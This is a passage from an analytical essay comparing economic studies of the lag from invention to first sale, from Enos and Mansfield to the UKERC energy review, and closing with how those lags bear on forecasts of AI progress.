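| Specifications | 8 | 19 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 29 | 50 | 35 | 57 | 59 |
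| Tooling and factory | 37 | 31 | 22 | 41 | 30 |
| Manufacturing start-up | 9 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Marketing start-up | 8 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

In the chemical industry, research took 62 per cent of the time but, by a separate figure, only 17 per cent of the cost. Across all three industries, the prototype and the factory accounted for two-thirds of the spending.

The stage times add up to about 140 per cent of the total project time because firms worked on several stages at once. A project that took five years would have taken seven if the firm had finished each stage before starting the next. Enos had assumed that the steps of an innovation follow one another when he argued that lags should form a bell curve, but in these firms the steps evidently overlapped.

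Overlapping the stages is one way to save time. A company can order its tools before it has finished testing the prototype, but if the tests go badly it has to pay for the tools again. It can also try several designs at once, knowing it will discard most of them. Mansfield reported that saving time tended to cost money, and that the amount depended on the firm's size and on how far the project was meant to advance beyond existing technology. The amount of overlap also seemed to depend on the firm's size, and on how rapidly the firm carried out the innovation.

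An invented example shows how this affects the lag. Suppose a company can bring a product to market in six years for $10 million or in four years for $15 million, and expects a profit of $3 million for each extra year of sales. Ignoring interest, the faster plan costs $5 million more and earns $6 million more, so the company chooses it, and a historian later records a lag of four years. If an extra year of sales were worth only $2 million, the faster plan would earn only $4 million more, so the company would choose the slower plan and the historian would record six years. The invention and the engineering problems are the same in both cases, so the difference in lag comes entirely from the profit expected from an extra year of sales.

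The oil companies behind the Fluid process also spent money to finish it sooner. Spending can speed up a project that a company has already decided to carry out, but in Lynn's averages, most of the lag comes before that decision. More spending on fluorescent lamps in 1930 would have shortened the lag only if General Electric had wanted to make them.

Not every project reaches the market, and averages of the lag leave out those that don't. Mansfield cites a study of several chemical and drug firms in which about 43 per cent of projects were never technically completed. Of those completed, about 45 per cent never went on sale, and about 62 per cent of the products that did were economic failures. Multiplied together, these averages imply that roughly 31 per cent of projects reached a first sale and 12 per cent succeeded economically.

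Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. It measured the time from the start of applied research to the first sale for both innovators and imitators. On average, imitators needed 70 per cent as long as the innovator and spent 65 per cent as much. For 14 of the products no imitator had appeared yet, so the figures for those are the innovating firm's estimates.

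An imitator already knows that the product works and that customers will buy it. If imitation still takes 70 per cent as long as innovation, most of the innovator's time probably went into work that each new firm has to repeat, such as designing a version, building a plant and getting it to run. But for about half the products, the ratio was either below 40 per cent or above 100 per cent. Some imitators were slow because the innovator had know-how not disclosed in its patents.

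The source of a technology also affected the speed of development in Japan. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield found that Japanese firms tended to develop and introduce new products faster and more cheaply than American firms, but apparently only when the technology came from outside the company. They also emphasized tooling, equipment and factories much more than American firms did, and marketing start-up less.

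### From academic finding to first sale

Near the end of his career, Mansfield measured another interval, from an academic discovery to the first product that depended on it. He wanted to know how much industry relies on recent university research and whether that research repays what society spends on it. In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) drew a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries and asked their research executives about the products and processes the firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985.

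The executives judged that about 11 per cent of the new products and 9 per cent of the new processes would have come at least a year later, if at all, without academic research from the previous 15 years. For these innovations, Mansfield asked for the average time between the academic finding and the first commercial introduction. If an innovation needed several findings, the clock started with the last of them. He asked the same about a second group, which the firms could have developed without the research, but only at much greater expense and with more delay:

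| Industry | Firms in sample | Lag if the research was essential (mean years) | Lag if it was a substantial help (mean years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Electrical equipment | 14 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Chemicals | 15 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Information processing | 25 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Drugs | 6 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Metals | 6 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Oil | 3 | Not available | Not available |
| Mean of the industries | | 7.0 | 6.4 |

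Some firms could only approximate the dates, but Mansfield thought the averages were reasonably accurate and estimated the standard error of each overall mean at about 0.6 years.

Larger firms took longer. His equation for the average lag at a firm is 5.72 years, plus 0.38 years for every billion dollars of annual sales, plus 5.68 years if the firm is in metals. It predicts 7.6 years for a chemical company with sales of $5 billion and 13.3 years for a metals company of the same size. But the equation accounts for only 30 per cent of the variation between firms, and the estimate for metals is based on at most six metals firms.

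Mansfield needed the lag to calculate the return on research, because benefits that arrive later are worth less today. He assumed that a year's academic research produced its first benefits seven years later, and that industry would have made the same innovations without it after another eight years. These assumptions gave a return to society of 28 per cent a year. With a lag of 14 years and everything else unchanged, his formula gives about 15 per cent.

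The same reasoning helps explain why he excluded research more than 15 years old. At an interest rate of 20 per cent, a dollar of benefits 20 years from now is worth about three cents. He added that the effects of older research are very hard to measure and may be a poor guide to the present. He also wanted a cautious estimate of the return. Some people in the drug industry told him that 15 years was too short, because academic research often took longer to reach a product.

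This rule is sensible for a study of returns, but as Mansfield himself pointed out, it means that no lag in the sample can be longer than 15 years. One of his own examples is industrial silicones, whose academic basis he credits to Kipping and another professor, Staudinger. By Klein's dates, silicones took 39 years to succeed commercially, so the rule would have excluded a silicone product counted from Kipping's early work.

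Mansfield's 15-year limit is enough to produce nearly all of the difference between his 7 years and Enos's 13.6, so the two figures do not show that the lag had halved. If the same limit is applied to Enos's thirty-five inventions, the six that took more than 15 years drop out. The remaining 29 have a mean of 7.4 years and a median of 7, even though most of Enos's cases date from before the Second World War.

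There is some evidence that the ceiling made less difference to innovations based on academic research. An earlier study by Gellman, which covered innovations from 1953 to 1973 and allowed lags of any length, found an average lag of 7.2 years for those based on academic research. Mansfield found the agreement with his own result reassuring but warned that the two samples differed in many ways. Companies with fewer than 100 employees had introduced almost 60 per cent of the academic-based innovations in Gellman's data, and some of them had probably been founded to exploit the research, whereas Mansfield had surveyed only major firms. He later collected similar data from 77 major firms for the years 1986 to 1994 (Mansfield, 1998, *Academic research and industrial innovation*).

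## Why the studies give different lags

The economists' averages run from about 7 years, for Mansfield's innovations based on academic research, to at least 20 for Lynn's major innovations. The studies cover different inventions and use different events to start and stop the clock. The means and medians below are recalculated wherever a list of cases allows it, and Lynn's range is the one that his group averages permit:

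| Study | Cases | How chosen | Clock starts | Clock stops | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enos, oil cracking | 9 | Very successful processes | Invention that first revealed the general idea | First commercial operation | 12.1 | 13 |
| Enos, many industries | 35 | Dates easy to find | Earliest conception in nearly commercial form | First commercial application or sale | 13.6 | 8 |
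| Klein, chemicals | 20 | Major inventions, mostly from Jewkes | Initial idea, at about the time of a patent application | First break-even year | 10.1 | 8 |
| Klein, Monsanto | 7 | One company's successful projects | First conception | First break-even year | 12.0 | 10 |
| Lynn | 20 | "Major" innovations | Basic discovery and proof of feasibility | Market introduction | 20–31 | Unknown |
| Mansfield, as reported by the commission | 12 | Important innovations in four industries | Invention | First use by a firm | About 14 | Unknown |
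| Mansfield, 1991 | 76 firms | New products and processes that needed recent academic research | Last academic finding needed | First commercial introduction | 7.0 | Unknown |

The studies' rules explain the longest and shortest lags fairly well. The basic discoveries in Lynn's study often came years before anyone had a product in mind, while Mansfield's 1991 study excluded research more than 15 years old.

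The rules explain the middle of the table less well. Klein's chemical inventions have a mean lag 3.5 years shorter than that of Enos's thirty-five inventions, though it should be longer, because a product normally breaks even some time after its first sale. Many of Klein's end dates seem to be first sales rather than break-even dates, and his list has only one lag above twenty years, compared with six in Enos's.

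The lags in two lists can differ because the lists use different rules for dating inventions, because they include different inventions, or both. Comparing the dates that several people have given for the same invention isolates the effect of the rules.

### Xerography under different rules

The studies give three different lags for xerography. Enos counted 13 years, from 1937 to 1950, when the Haloid Corporation first used or sold it commercially. The teaching text *How Is Science Done?* also ends in 1950 but starts in 1935, for a lag of 15 years. The Battelle study that Klein cites starts in 1937, like Enos, but ends in 1959, for a lag of 22 years.

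Klein's dates, taken from James Bright, run from 1934 to the first break-even year in 1955–57, a span of 21 to 23 years. Counting to the office copier instead gives about 25 years.

Any of the starting dates can be combined with any of the end dates:

| Clock starts | First sale or use, 1950 | First break-even year, 1955–57 | Battelle's end date, 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 (Bright) | 16 | 21–23 | 25 |
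| 1935 (teaching text) | 15 | 20–22 | 24 |
| 1937 (Enos and Battelle) | 13 | 18–20 | 22 |

The lags differ mostly because the studies use different dates for xerography's arrival. The choice of end date changes the lag by nine years, compared with three at most for the start date. Battelle's end date of 1959 is close to the arrival of the office copier, but Klein describes it as the "first realization", which could equally well mean Haloid's first sale nine years earlier.

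The right end date depends on what the lag is for. An investor deciding how long to support a similar project needs the break-even year. Someone studying office work would do better with the year the office copier went on sale, because the machines sold earlier were used to make printing plates and did little to change how typists made copies.

For other inventions the start matters more. Enos and *How Is Science Done?* have five cases in common:

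| Invention | Enos | Years | Teaching text | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-winding watch | 1922–1928 | 6 | 1923–1939 | 16 |
| Nylon | 1928–1939 | 11 | 1927–1939 | 12 |
| Radar | 1922–1935 | 13 | 1907–1939 | 32 |
| Xerography | 1937–1950 | 13 | 1935–1950 | 15 |
| Zipper | 1891–1918 | 27 | 1883–1913 | 30 |
| Mean | | 14 | | 21 |

Both lists cover the same five inventions, but the mean lag is 50% longer in the teaching text. Its lags total 35 years more, 25 from earlier starting dates and 10 from later end dates. The invention with the longest lag is the zipper in one list and radar in the other. The teaching text heads its columns "conception" and "realization", which are loose enough terms to allow dates this far apart.

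### Seven inventions that Enos and Klein both dated

Klein's chemical table and Enos's list of thirty-five share seven inventions, and both men relied largely on the Jewkes histories for them. Four of the lags are identical: DDT (3 years), streptomycin (5), nylon (11) and polyester (12). The lags for the hardening of fats differ by one year. Plexiglas took three years by Enos's dates and six by Klein's, because Klein's start date is one year later than Enos's and his end date is four years later.

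The large disagreement is over crease-resistant fabric. Enos dated the invention from 1918, which gives a lag of 14 years, and Klein dated it from 1929, which gives a lag of 3. Neither explained his choice. Enos probably counted from the start of the research and Klein from its result. Klein also used the second edition of the Jewkes book, so a revised account of the invention may have contributed to the difference.

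If 1918 was only the start of the research, 1929 fits Enos's rule better. It would also match how both men treated DDT, whose lag they counted from the discovery. Counting from the start of Geigy's search would have made that lag about 23 years instead of 3.

The seven inventions have a mean lag of 8.0 years by Enos's dates and 6.7 by Klein's. Without the crease-resistant fabric, which has one doubtful date, the means are 7.0 and 7.3, so Klein's mean becomes the longer one.

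The two studies that agree on nylon took the same years from the same history, so their agreement doesn't test whether 1928 is the right year to start counting the lag.

### How many separate inventions there are

Enos's two tables and Klein's two together have 71 entries, if each cracking process counts once. Seven of these are repeats, and Klein's entry for catalytic cracking overlaps with Enos's refinery table, which covers the subject in more detail. Dropping these eight leaves 63 separate inventions, about 35 of them from the Jewkes book.

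A long list reduces the effect of random errors, because some dates will be too early and others too late, but it does not correct a consistent bias in dating. If the Jewkes histories placed inventions two years too early on average, the mean of 35 lags taken from them would be two years too long, and adding more cases from the same book would not reduce the error.

The shared cases also make the two lists agree more closely than they otherwise would. Enos's thirty-five inventions and Klein's twenty both have a median lag of 8 years, but Klein's list includes seven inventions that Enos had already counted, most of them with short lags. Without those seven, the median is still 8 years for Enos's remaining twenty-eight but 11 years for Klein's remaining thirteen, so the matching medians are not independent confirmation.

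Other apparent confirmations may not be separate evidence either. The 14 years that the commission attributed to Mansfield may actually be Enos's mean. Lynn's twenty cases could overlap with Enos's, but nobody can check without knowing which cases they were. Later lists have the same problem. For example, *How Is Science Done?* gives exactly the same dates as Battelle for the heart pacemaker, hybrid corn and the videotape recorder.

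Pooling the 63 inventions, with Enos's dates for the shared ones, gives a mean lag of 12.9 years and a median of 9. The mean falls within the familiar range of ten to fifteen years, but only 19 of the inventions do; 32 took less than ten years and 12 took more than fifteen. The pool mixes first sales with break-even years, so it describes the published figures but doesn't give a better estimate of the lag.

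### What happens when only successes count

All the cases were inventions that reached the market. When Enos discussed the profits from cracking, he wrote that the innovations were all very successful, "this being the criterion for their selection". But Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, point out that the overwhelming majority of inventions recorded at the American Patent Office never became commercial products.

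A hypothetical example shows how this can affect an average. Suppose engineers make ten inventions in 1940. Five reach the market after 3, 5, 8, 12 and 16 years, and three more after 25, 35 and 50 years. The other two never reach the market.

A historian who collects successful inventions in 1960 finds the first five. Their mean lag is 44 ÷ 5 = 8.8 years, and their median is 8. A historian who does the same in 1990 finds eight, with a mean of 154 ÷ 8 = 19.3 years and a median of 14. The 1990 figures are higher only because three slower inventions reached the market after 1960.

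Neither historian counts the two abandoned inventions. They have no lag to include in a mean, but they can be included in a median by ranking them as longer than all the others. The middle two of the ten values are then 16 and 25, which gives a median of 20.5 years. Somebody who picked one of the ten at random in 1940 would have had to wait about twenty years for an even chance of seeing it on sale, whereas the list from 1960 suggests a wait of eight years.

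The historian of 1960 could have avoided much of the error by starting from a list of inventions instead of a list of products. He could then have reported that five of the ten inventions had reached the market within 16 years, which would have remained true however long the others took. Such a list must include inventions that had not succeeded, and a book of famous cases does not record those.

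Leaving out abandoned projects may or may not shorten the average lag, depending on why they were abandoned. A company that drops whatever is taking too long removes lags that would have been long, but one that drops products because few people want them may remove some that it could have launched in a year. On a list that follows inventions from the year they were made, leaving out those still waiting for a first sale can only make the average too short, because their lags are always longer than the time that has passed.

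### Looking back for ancestors

Success can also lengthen a measured lag, because it gives people a reason to search for a product's origins. Suppose the historian of 1960 learns that the quickest invention in the example, with a lag of 3 years, resembled a laboratory curiosity from 1900. If the historian counts from 1900, the lag becomes 43 years. The mean lag of the five successes rises from 8.8 years to 16.8, and the median from 8 to 12.

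This brings the mean closer to the 19.3 years for all eight successes, but only by coincidence. The historian has turned the quickest case into the slowest and still left out the three that really were slow. In a real list, errors in opposite directions might cancel or one might outweigh the other, and a reader can't tell which from the average alone.

The fluorescent lamp in Enos's study is the clearest real example. People remember Becquerel's 1859 tube as the lamp's origin because manufacturers sold a similar lamp in 1938. Nobody traces the origins of a lamp that never went on sale. An observer in 1859 could not have known which laboratory devices would lead to a product, so 1859 could be chosen as the start of the lag only in hindsight.

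### Major inventions and ordinary ones

The lists also favour important inventions, which may take longer than most. Sanders (1962), in *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity*, instead used a survey of patents, whose sample included patents issued in 1938, 1948 and 1952. Inventors reported how long they had taken from conceiving the invention to being ready to apply for a patent. The answers varied widely, but the mean was about 9 months for patents that the inventor had assigned, usually to an employer, and over 20 months for the rest.

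Many of the assigned inventions that companies used were already in use before the patent application. American law allowed up to twelve months of commercial use before the application. If a factory adopted an invention six months before the application, the lag measured from the application is minus six months. The lag from conception might be less than a year or several years, depending on how long the inventor had worked on it.

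Sanders measured inventive activity and did not calculate a lag to first sale. It is also easier for a company to use an improvement in its own plant than to launch a product. Still, his evidence suggests that many ordinary inventions inside companies went into use quickly, without the years that Carlson and Houdry spent looking for a backer. Palmberg (2002), in *Successful innovation*, similarly found "surprisingly short" times to commercialization in a Finnish database covering many industries and types of innovation.

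A sample of major inventions is suitable for studying major inventions, but its average lag is likely to be too long for minor ones, such as a new kind of bottle cap or a better valve, even if every date is correct.

### Whether an innovation has a starting date

Kline and Rosenberg object, more fundamentally, to treating an innovation as "a well-defined, homogeneous thing" that enters the economy on a precise date. If they are right, the studies disagree about the dates partly because an innovation has no single correct date.

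They criticize what they call the linear model, in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing, because it leaves out feedback. Engineers change a design after testing it, and the company changes it again after customers complain. A problem found during production can send people back to research, or even create a new branch of science. In their own model, work starts with a design, and people draw on existing knowledge at every stage. They turn to new research only when that knowledge is not enough.

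This is a problem for a rule like Lynn's, which measures the lag from a basic discovery. Inventors built the bicycle without a theory of why it stays upright, so it has no such discovery to measure from. Kline and Rosenberg also cite a tabulation of more than 1,000 successful innovations, in which almost three-quarters began with a perceived market need and a quarter with a technical opportunity. When the need comes first, as it did with Freon, a company may already be waiting for the invention, and the lag from invention to first sale can be very short. Measuring from the need instead would give a longer interval.

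The end date is also uncertain. Britain introduced a jet airliner, the Comet, before the United States did, but American aircraft soon won the market because they performed much better. A first-sale rule would date the jet airliner from the Comet, even though most airlines started with a different jet.

A lag can also reflect a lack of demand rather than the difficulty of the work. Chemists had largely completed the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but synthetic rubber became economically important only a quarter of a century later, when the Second World War cut off supplies of natural rubber. Until then natural rubber was cheap, and Kline and Rosenberg say that synthetic rubber "deserved to be neglected".

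Some of the largest improvements have no date. A power station needed seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s. The gain came from better alloys, boilers and turbines and many smaller changes, and most people could not name any of them. This improvement has no lag to put in a table, so the tables cover only innovations that look like separate events.

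The objection defeats the idea that each innovation has one true lag, but it does not make measuring lags pointless. Jewkes admitted that invention and development merge, but Klein reports that he insisted the distinction was fundamental. A dating rule can likewise be useful without being the only possible one. The number of years from a product's first patent application to its first sale is definite, whether or not the application counts as the invention. If a researcher states the rule and applies it to every case, others can check the dates and compare groups of products.

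Such a comparison is most reliable when any error in the starting dates is the same for both groups. If the rule sets the starting date two years too early for both chemicals and machines, the difference between their average lags is still correct. Neither Enos nor Klein fully met this standard, as their starting dates for the fluorescent lamp and silicones show.

Even when everyone measures the lag from patent application to first use correctly, it can mislead if patenting behaviour changes. Sanders explains that an individual inventor usually had to patent an invention and sell it before anyone would use it, whereas a company could use its own invention first and apply for the patent later. Companies received 18 per cent of American patents in 1901 and 62 per cent in 1957. This shift could have shortened the average lag even if every invention took just as long as before to get from conception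 to use.

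## Later counts of the same interval

A later count can test the ten-to-fifteen-year average only if it also measures the time from invention to first sale. Two sets of cases come close: nine that the research institute Battelle published in 1973, and thirteen from a British review of energy and consumer technologies. Other later figures range from six to 39 years, but their intervals start or end at different events.

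### Battelle's nine innovations

Battelle followed each innovation from its first conception to its "first realization". The dates below come from Klein, whose table calls the end point commercial success:

| Innovation | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videotape recorder | 1950 | 1956 | 6 |
| Oral contraceptive | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |
| Organophosphorus insecticides | 1934 | 1947 | 13 |
| Green revolution wheat | 1950 | 1966 | 16 |
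| Hybrid small grains | 1937 | 1956 | 19 |
| Electrophotography (xerography) | 1937 | 1959 | 22 |
| Magnetic ferrites | 1933 | 1955 | 22 |
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1933 | 25 |
| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |

The mean is 18.2 years and the median 19. Only the insecticides took between ten and fifteen years.

Engineers could build the videotape recorder with existing technology. The pacemaker's developers faced social taboos, opposition inside and outside the medical profession, and the diversion of medical resources during the Second World War. A more serious obstacle was probably that the electronics and materials they needed did not exist yet. Much of the pacemaker's 32-year interval may therefore have been spent waiting for other people's inventions, just as the fluorescent lamp's developers had to wait for a suitable discharge tube. Under Enos's rule, which required a design close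 to the commercial form, the interval might have started later.

Xerography is the only innovation in both Battelle's sample and Enos's list of thirty-five, so the two samples are nearly independent. Battelle's mean falls to 17.2 years and its median to 16 if Enos's dates for xerography are used.

Klein's claim that lags were not getting shorter relied heavily on the three innovations completed in 1960 or later, which averaged 19 years. Those three took 9, 16 and 32 years, a spread so wide that their average is very weak evidence about the period.

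### What the British average of 39 years includes

The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) took up the question because of climate policy. UKERC's *A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies* (December 2015) explains that some people wanted governments to spend less on deploying existing low-carbon technologies and more on research into new ones. That would help only if the new technologies could arrive in time. The review covered 14 innovations and found an average of 39 years from invention to widespread commercialization, according to a newspaper column, *It takes long from invention to commercialization* (Gopalakrishnan, 2017).

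This is nearly three times Enos's mean of 13.6 years, but about half of it comes after the product has entered the market. *Innovation in energy*, Gross's presentation on a 14-innovation version of the review, gives the mean time from invention to market introduction as 15.2 years for consumer and energy-using products and 25.8 years for electricity generation. Ten of the innovations are in the first group and four in the second, so the overall mean is about 18 years.

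Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, later published dates for thirteen innovations. They generally dated an invention from the first laboratory test of a prototype. Market introduction was the year the product became commercially available or, for electricity generation, the year the first commercial units supplied the grid. They called a technology widespread once the number in use, or the installed capacity, reached 20 per cent of its peak:

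| Technology and market | Invention | Market introduction | Years | Widespread use | Years from invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television (global) | 1988 | 1993 | 5 | 2008 | 20 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb (UK) | 1976 | 1981 | 5 | 2008 | 32 |
| Cash machine (UK) | 1964 | 1971 | 7 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED light (UK) | 1992 | 2002 | 10 | Not by 2016 | More than 24 |
| Lithium-ion battery (global) | 1979 | 1991 | 12 | 2006 | 27 |
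| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 13 | 1999 | 29 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 18 | 1980 | 39 |
| Video cassette recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 19 | 1983 | 27 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 1957 | 1979 | 22 | 1997 | 40 |
| Car (US) | 1885 | 1908 | 23 | 1954 | 69 |
| Cathode-ray television (US) | 1912 | 1938 | 26 | 1956 | 44 |
| Solar power (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 37 | 2009 | 55 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine (UK) | 1949 | 1990 | 41 | 1995 | 46 |

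The median is 18 years to market introduction and 32 to widespread use. The second figure depends heavily on later events. It was 69 years for the car, which counted as widespread only in 1954, when the number of American household vehicles first passed a fifth of the 258 million reached in 2014. This result surprised Gross and colleagues, who attributed it mainly to the growth of population and incomes over the century. If the American market had stopped growing in 1960, the car would have counted as widespread much earlier.

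The years to market introduction are closer to the older lags, but several still end after the first sale. Gross and colleagues start the car's commercial life with the Ford Model T in 1908, although they quote a history that dates the American industry's commercial existence from 1900. Barclays installed cash machines in London in 1967, four years before the date in the table. Philips released a compact fluorescent bulb in the United States in 1980, a year before such bulbs appeared in the British figures. Manufacturers sold large combined-cycle gas turbines for use in Japan and France in 1970, but European rules restricting gas-fired generation from 1975 to 1990 helped delay the British market.

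Using these four earlier dates lowers the mean from 18.3 years to 15.8, and the median from 18 to 15. The 37-year interval for solar power ends with a German programme to put grid-connected panels on roofs, but Bell Laboratories built a panel to power telephone lines in Georgia in 1955, a year after inventing the cell. If that panel counts as the first commercial application, the mean and the median both fall further, to 13 years.

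Some of the starting dates are also early, because they mark a proposal or a concept rather than a laboratory test of a prototype. The interval for nuclear power starts with a British committee's 1941 proposal to use uranium as a source of power, and the interval for the mobile phone starts when Bell Labs presented the concept.

### Nineteen cases missing from Enos's list

Battelle's cases and the British ones can be combined, but both include the video recorder. Battelle's six-year lag ends in 1956, when Ampex released the first practical magnetic tape video recorder. Gross and colleagues treat that machine as the invention and count another 19 years to Sony's Betamax cassette recorder. Both lags are reasonable, since one ends with the first practical recorder and the other with a cassette machine for consumers. Together they give 25 years from Battelle's first conception to Betamax.

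Nineteen new cases remain if we count the video recorder once, with Battelle's dates, and exclude xerography and television, which Enos had already counted. With the four earlier sale dates, their mean lag is 15.9 years and their median is 15. Five took less than ten years, five took ten to fifteen, and nine took longer. If the solar lag ends in 1955, the mean falls to 14.0 years and the median to 13.

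The later cases therefore nearly match the old average, but not the median of 8 years in Enos's list. A few extremely long lags raised his mean. In the newer group, long lags are common, but none is as long as the cotton picker's 53 years.

The choice of technologies probably explains part of this. Seven of the nineteen are crops or ways of generating electricity, neither of which appears in Enos's list. If solar power's interval is taken to end in 1991, all seven took at least 16 years, and their mean is 22.6. Plant breeders have to grow and select successive generations, and a power technology has to work at a large scale before a utility will rely on it. The other twelve cases have a mean of 12.0 years and a median of 11. The results suggested this division, and twelve cases are few, so these figures are only a rough indication that consumer goods, chemicals and equipment still fit the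 familiar range.

The new cases do not show whether selecting successful technologies biased the older averages. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had succeeded in at least some markets, partly because good data existed for them, and Battelle's nine had all reached the market too.

### Finished products waiting for customers

A product may sell very little for years after its first sale. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, measured the time from finished product to substantial sales for 32 household durables that succeeded in the United States. They called this "incubation time", but it has almost nothing in common with Lynn's incubation period, which ends before commercial development begins.

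They measure the interval from the year of the last patent application before launch, which they took as a sign that development was essentially complete, to the point when substantial sales data begin. By a convention in sales forecasting, that point is roughly when sales reach 1 to 3 per cent of their peak or cumulative level.

The mean interval from invention to first sale was 8.3 years. Kohli and colleagues report a median of 7, but the lags in their table give 7.5. The electric knife took less than a year, and the dishwasher 23 years, from 1889 to 1912. Twenty of the products took less than ten years, nine took ten to fifteen, and three took more than fifteen.

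These figures look like confirmation of Enos's median of 8 years, but the clocks start and stop at different points. The fluorescent lamp took 4 years by the dates of Kohli and colleagues, from 1934 to 1938, and 79 by Enos's. For television, the different starting dates also produce most of the disagreement:

| Count | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | 1927 | 1939 | 12 |
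| Enos | 1919 | 1941 | 22 |
| Gross and colleagues | 1912 | 1938 | 26 |

The end dates for television are within three years of one another, whereas the starting dates are up to 15 years apart.

The late end point can also lengthen a lag. Inventors patented the modern zipper in 1913, but sales did not take off until the 1930s, so the lag is at least 17 years by the rule Kohli and colleagues used. Enos's date for the first sale, 1918, falls near the start of that period. Across their sample, the later start shortens the average lag and the later end lengthens it, so the average's closeness to Enos's median is partly luck.

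Kohli and colleagues suggest several reasons for the wait. A small company may not be able to afford to promote its product, and a large one may hold back a product that would compete with its existing ones. Some products need others before they are useful, as cellular phones need transmission towers. Customers may also wait for the price to fall.

Products with longer incubation times also tended to take longer from launch to peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68. Kohli and colleagues then tested forecasts that combined early sales with the record of similar products. Adding the incubation time reduced the average error from 33.1 to 26.1 per cent. The incubation time is therefore useful to companies, even though it cannot confirm the older averages.

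### Counts that begin with science or end with a mature market

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, found that the formative phase of sixteen energy technologies lasted 22 years on average. This phase covers early experimentation and the formation of a market. According to Gross and colleagues, one of the markers Bento and Wilson use for its end is 10 per cent of the market's eventual size. A technology normally reaches that point well after its first sale, so the lag to first sale could be much shorter than 22 years.

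Other researchers start the interval at a scientific paper. In a large study linking patents to earlier research, Ahmadpoor and Jones found that the papers a patent cites directly appeared about six years before it. Their interval ends at the patent, which is roughly where Klein's begins, and their study includes patents on inventions that nobody sold. In 1991, Mansfield followed academic research through to a product, but counted only research from the fifteen years before the product.

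Suppose a scientist publishes a paper in 1990, an engineer who cites it applies for a patent in 1996, and a company first sells the product in 2006. The interval from paper to patent is six years, and the lag from invention to first sale is ten. One cannot calculate the second number from the first. Adding the six-year average to Enos's 13.6 years would not give a sound estimate of how long science takes to reach the market either, because the two averages describe different inventions.

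## What the figures can say about AI

Some people argue from past inventions that human-level AI is a long way off. They say present methods will never match people at every kind of mental work, so human-level AI requires a conceptual advance that nobody has made yet. Major inventions have usually taken a decade or more to get from the idea to the market, and they expect a new idea in AI to take about as long, counting from when somebody has it.

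The argument is strongest when it doesn't depend on an exact average. Suppose someone agrees that human-level AI needs a new idea but still expects it to be on sale within five years. In Enos's table, 26 of the 35 inventions took more than five years, so even if the idea came tomorrow, its development would have to go faster than all of those. The Fluid cracking process took four years from the start of its main development work, with several oil companies paying for it and a war approaching.

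"A decade or more" overstates the record, though. Only 14 of Enos's inventions took ten years or longer, and the median was 8 years. Lynn's averages fit the phrase better, but they count from basic discoveries, which can be much older than any plan for a product. If a new idea in AI resembles the inventions in Enos's table, it has about a one-in-four chance of reaching the market within five years and a 63 per cent chance within ten.

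### Narayanan and Kapoor, and their critics

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that "AI needs a new paradigm" does not imply "AI is far off". Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. He asks how much of a new paradigm AI would need, and lists the landmarks that led to today's language models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to "chain of thought" in 2024, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

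The size of the missing idea affects which past cases are relevant. OpenAI was selling models that used chain of thought in the year to which Alexander dates the idea. If the missing idea is a similar addition to existing models, the ordinary improvements in Sanders's patent survey are a better comparison than nylon or the jet engine. Companies used many of those improvements before applying for a patent. The old averages are more relevant if the new method has little in common with existing ones.

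The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a closely related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They use "invention" for new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the products and applications that people can use. Adoption and diffusion come afterwards. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

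The view of AI as normal technology doesn't rely on an average lag from invention to first sale, and most of the delays it describes come after the first sale. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) predicts slow effects even if AI's capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to the view, nor a breakthrough less so. Either this view or the claim that a new paradigm would take a decade to reach the market could be right without the other.

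The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that many of them don't need an institution's permission. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

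The AI Futures Project's larger disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 the group expected this within two to ten years. The first users would be the AI companies, which are skilled at using AI and face little regulation. If a company uses an invention in its own research as soon as it works, the lag to first use could be close to zero, as it was for the factory improvements Sanders described.

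Another reply, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), disputes the comparison with electricity on the grounds that earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and is weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. This is a good objection to treating electricity's timetable as a forecast. But the lag depends on institutions as well as on the technology, so their slowness still matters to anyone estimating how long AI will take.

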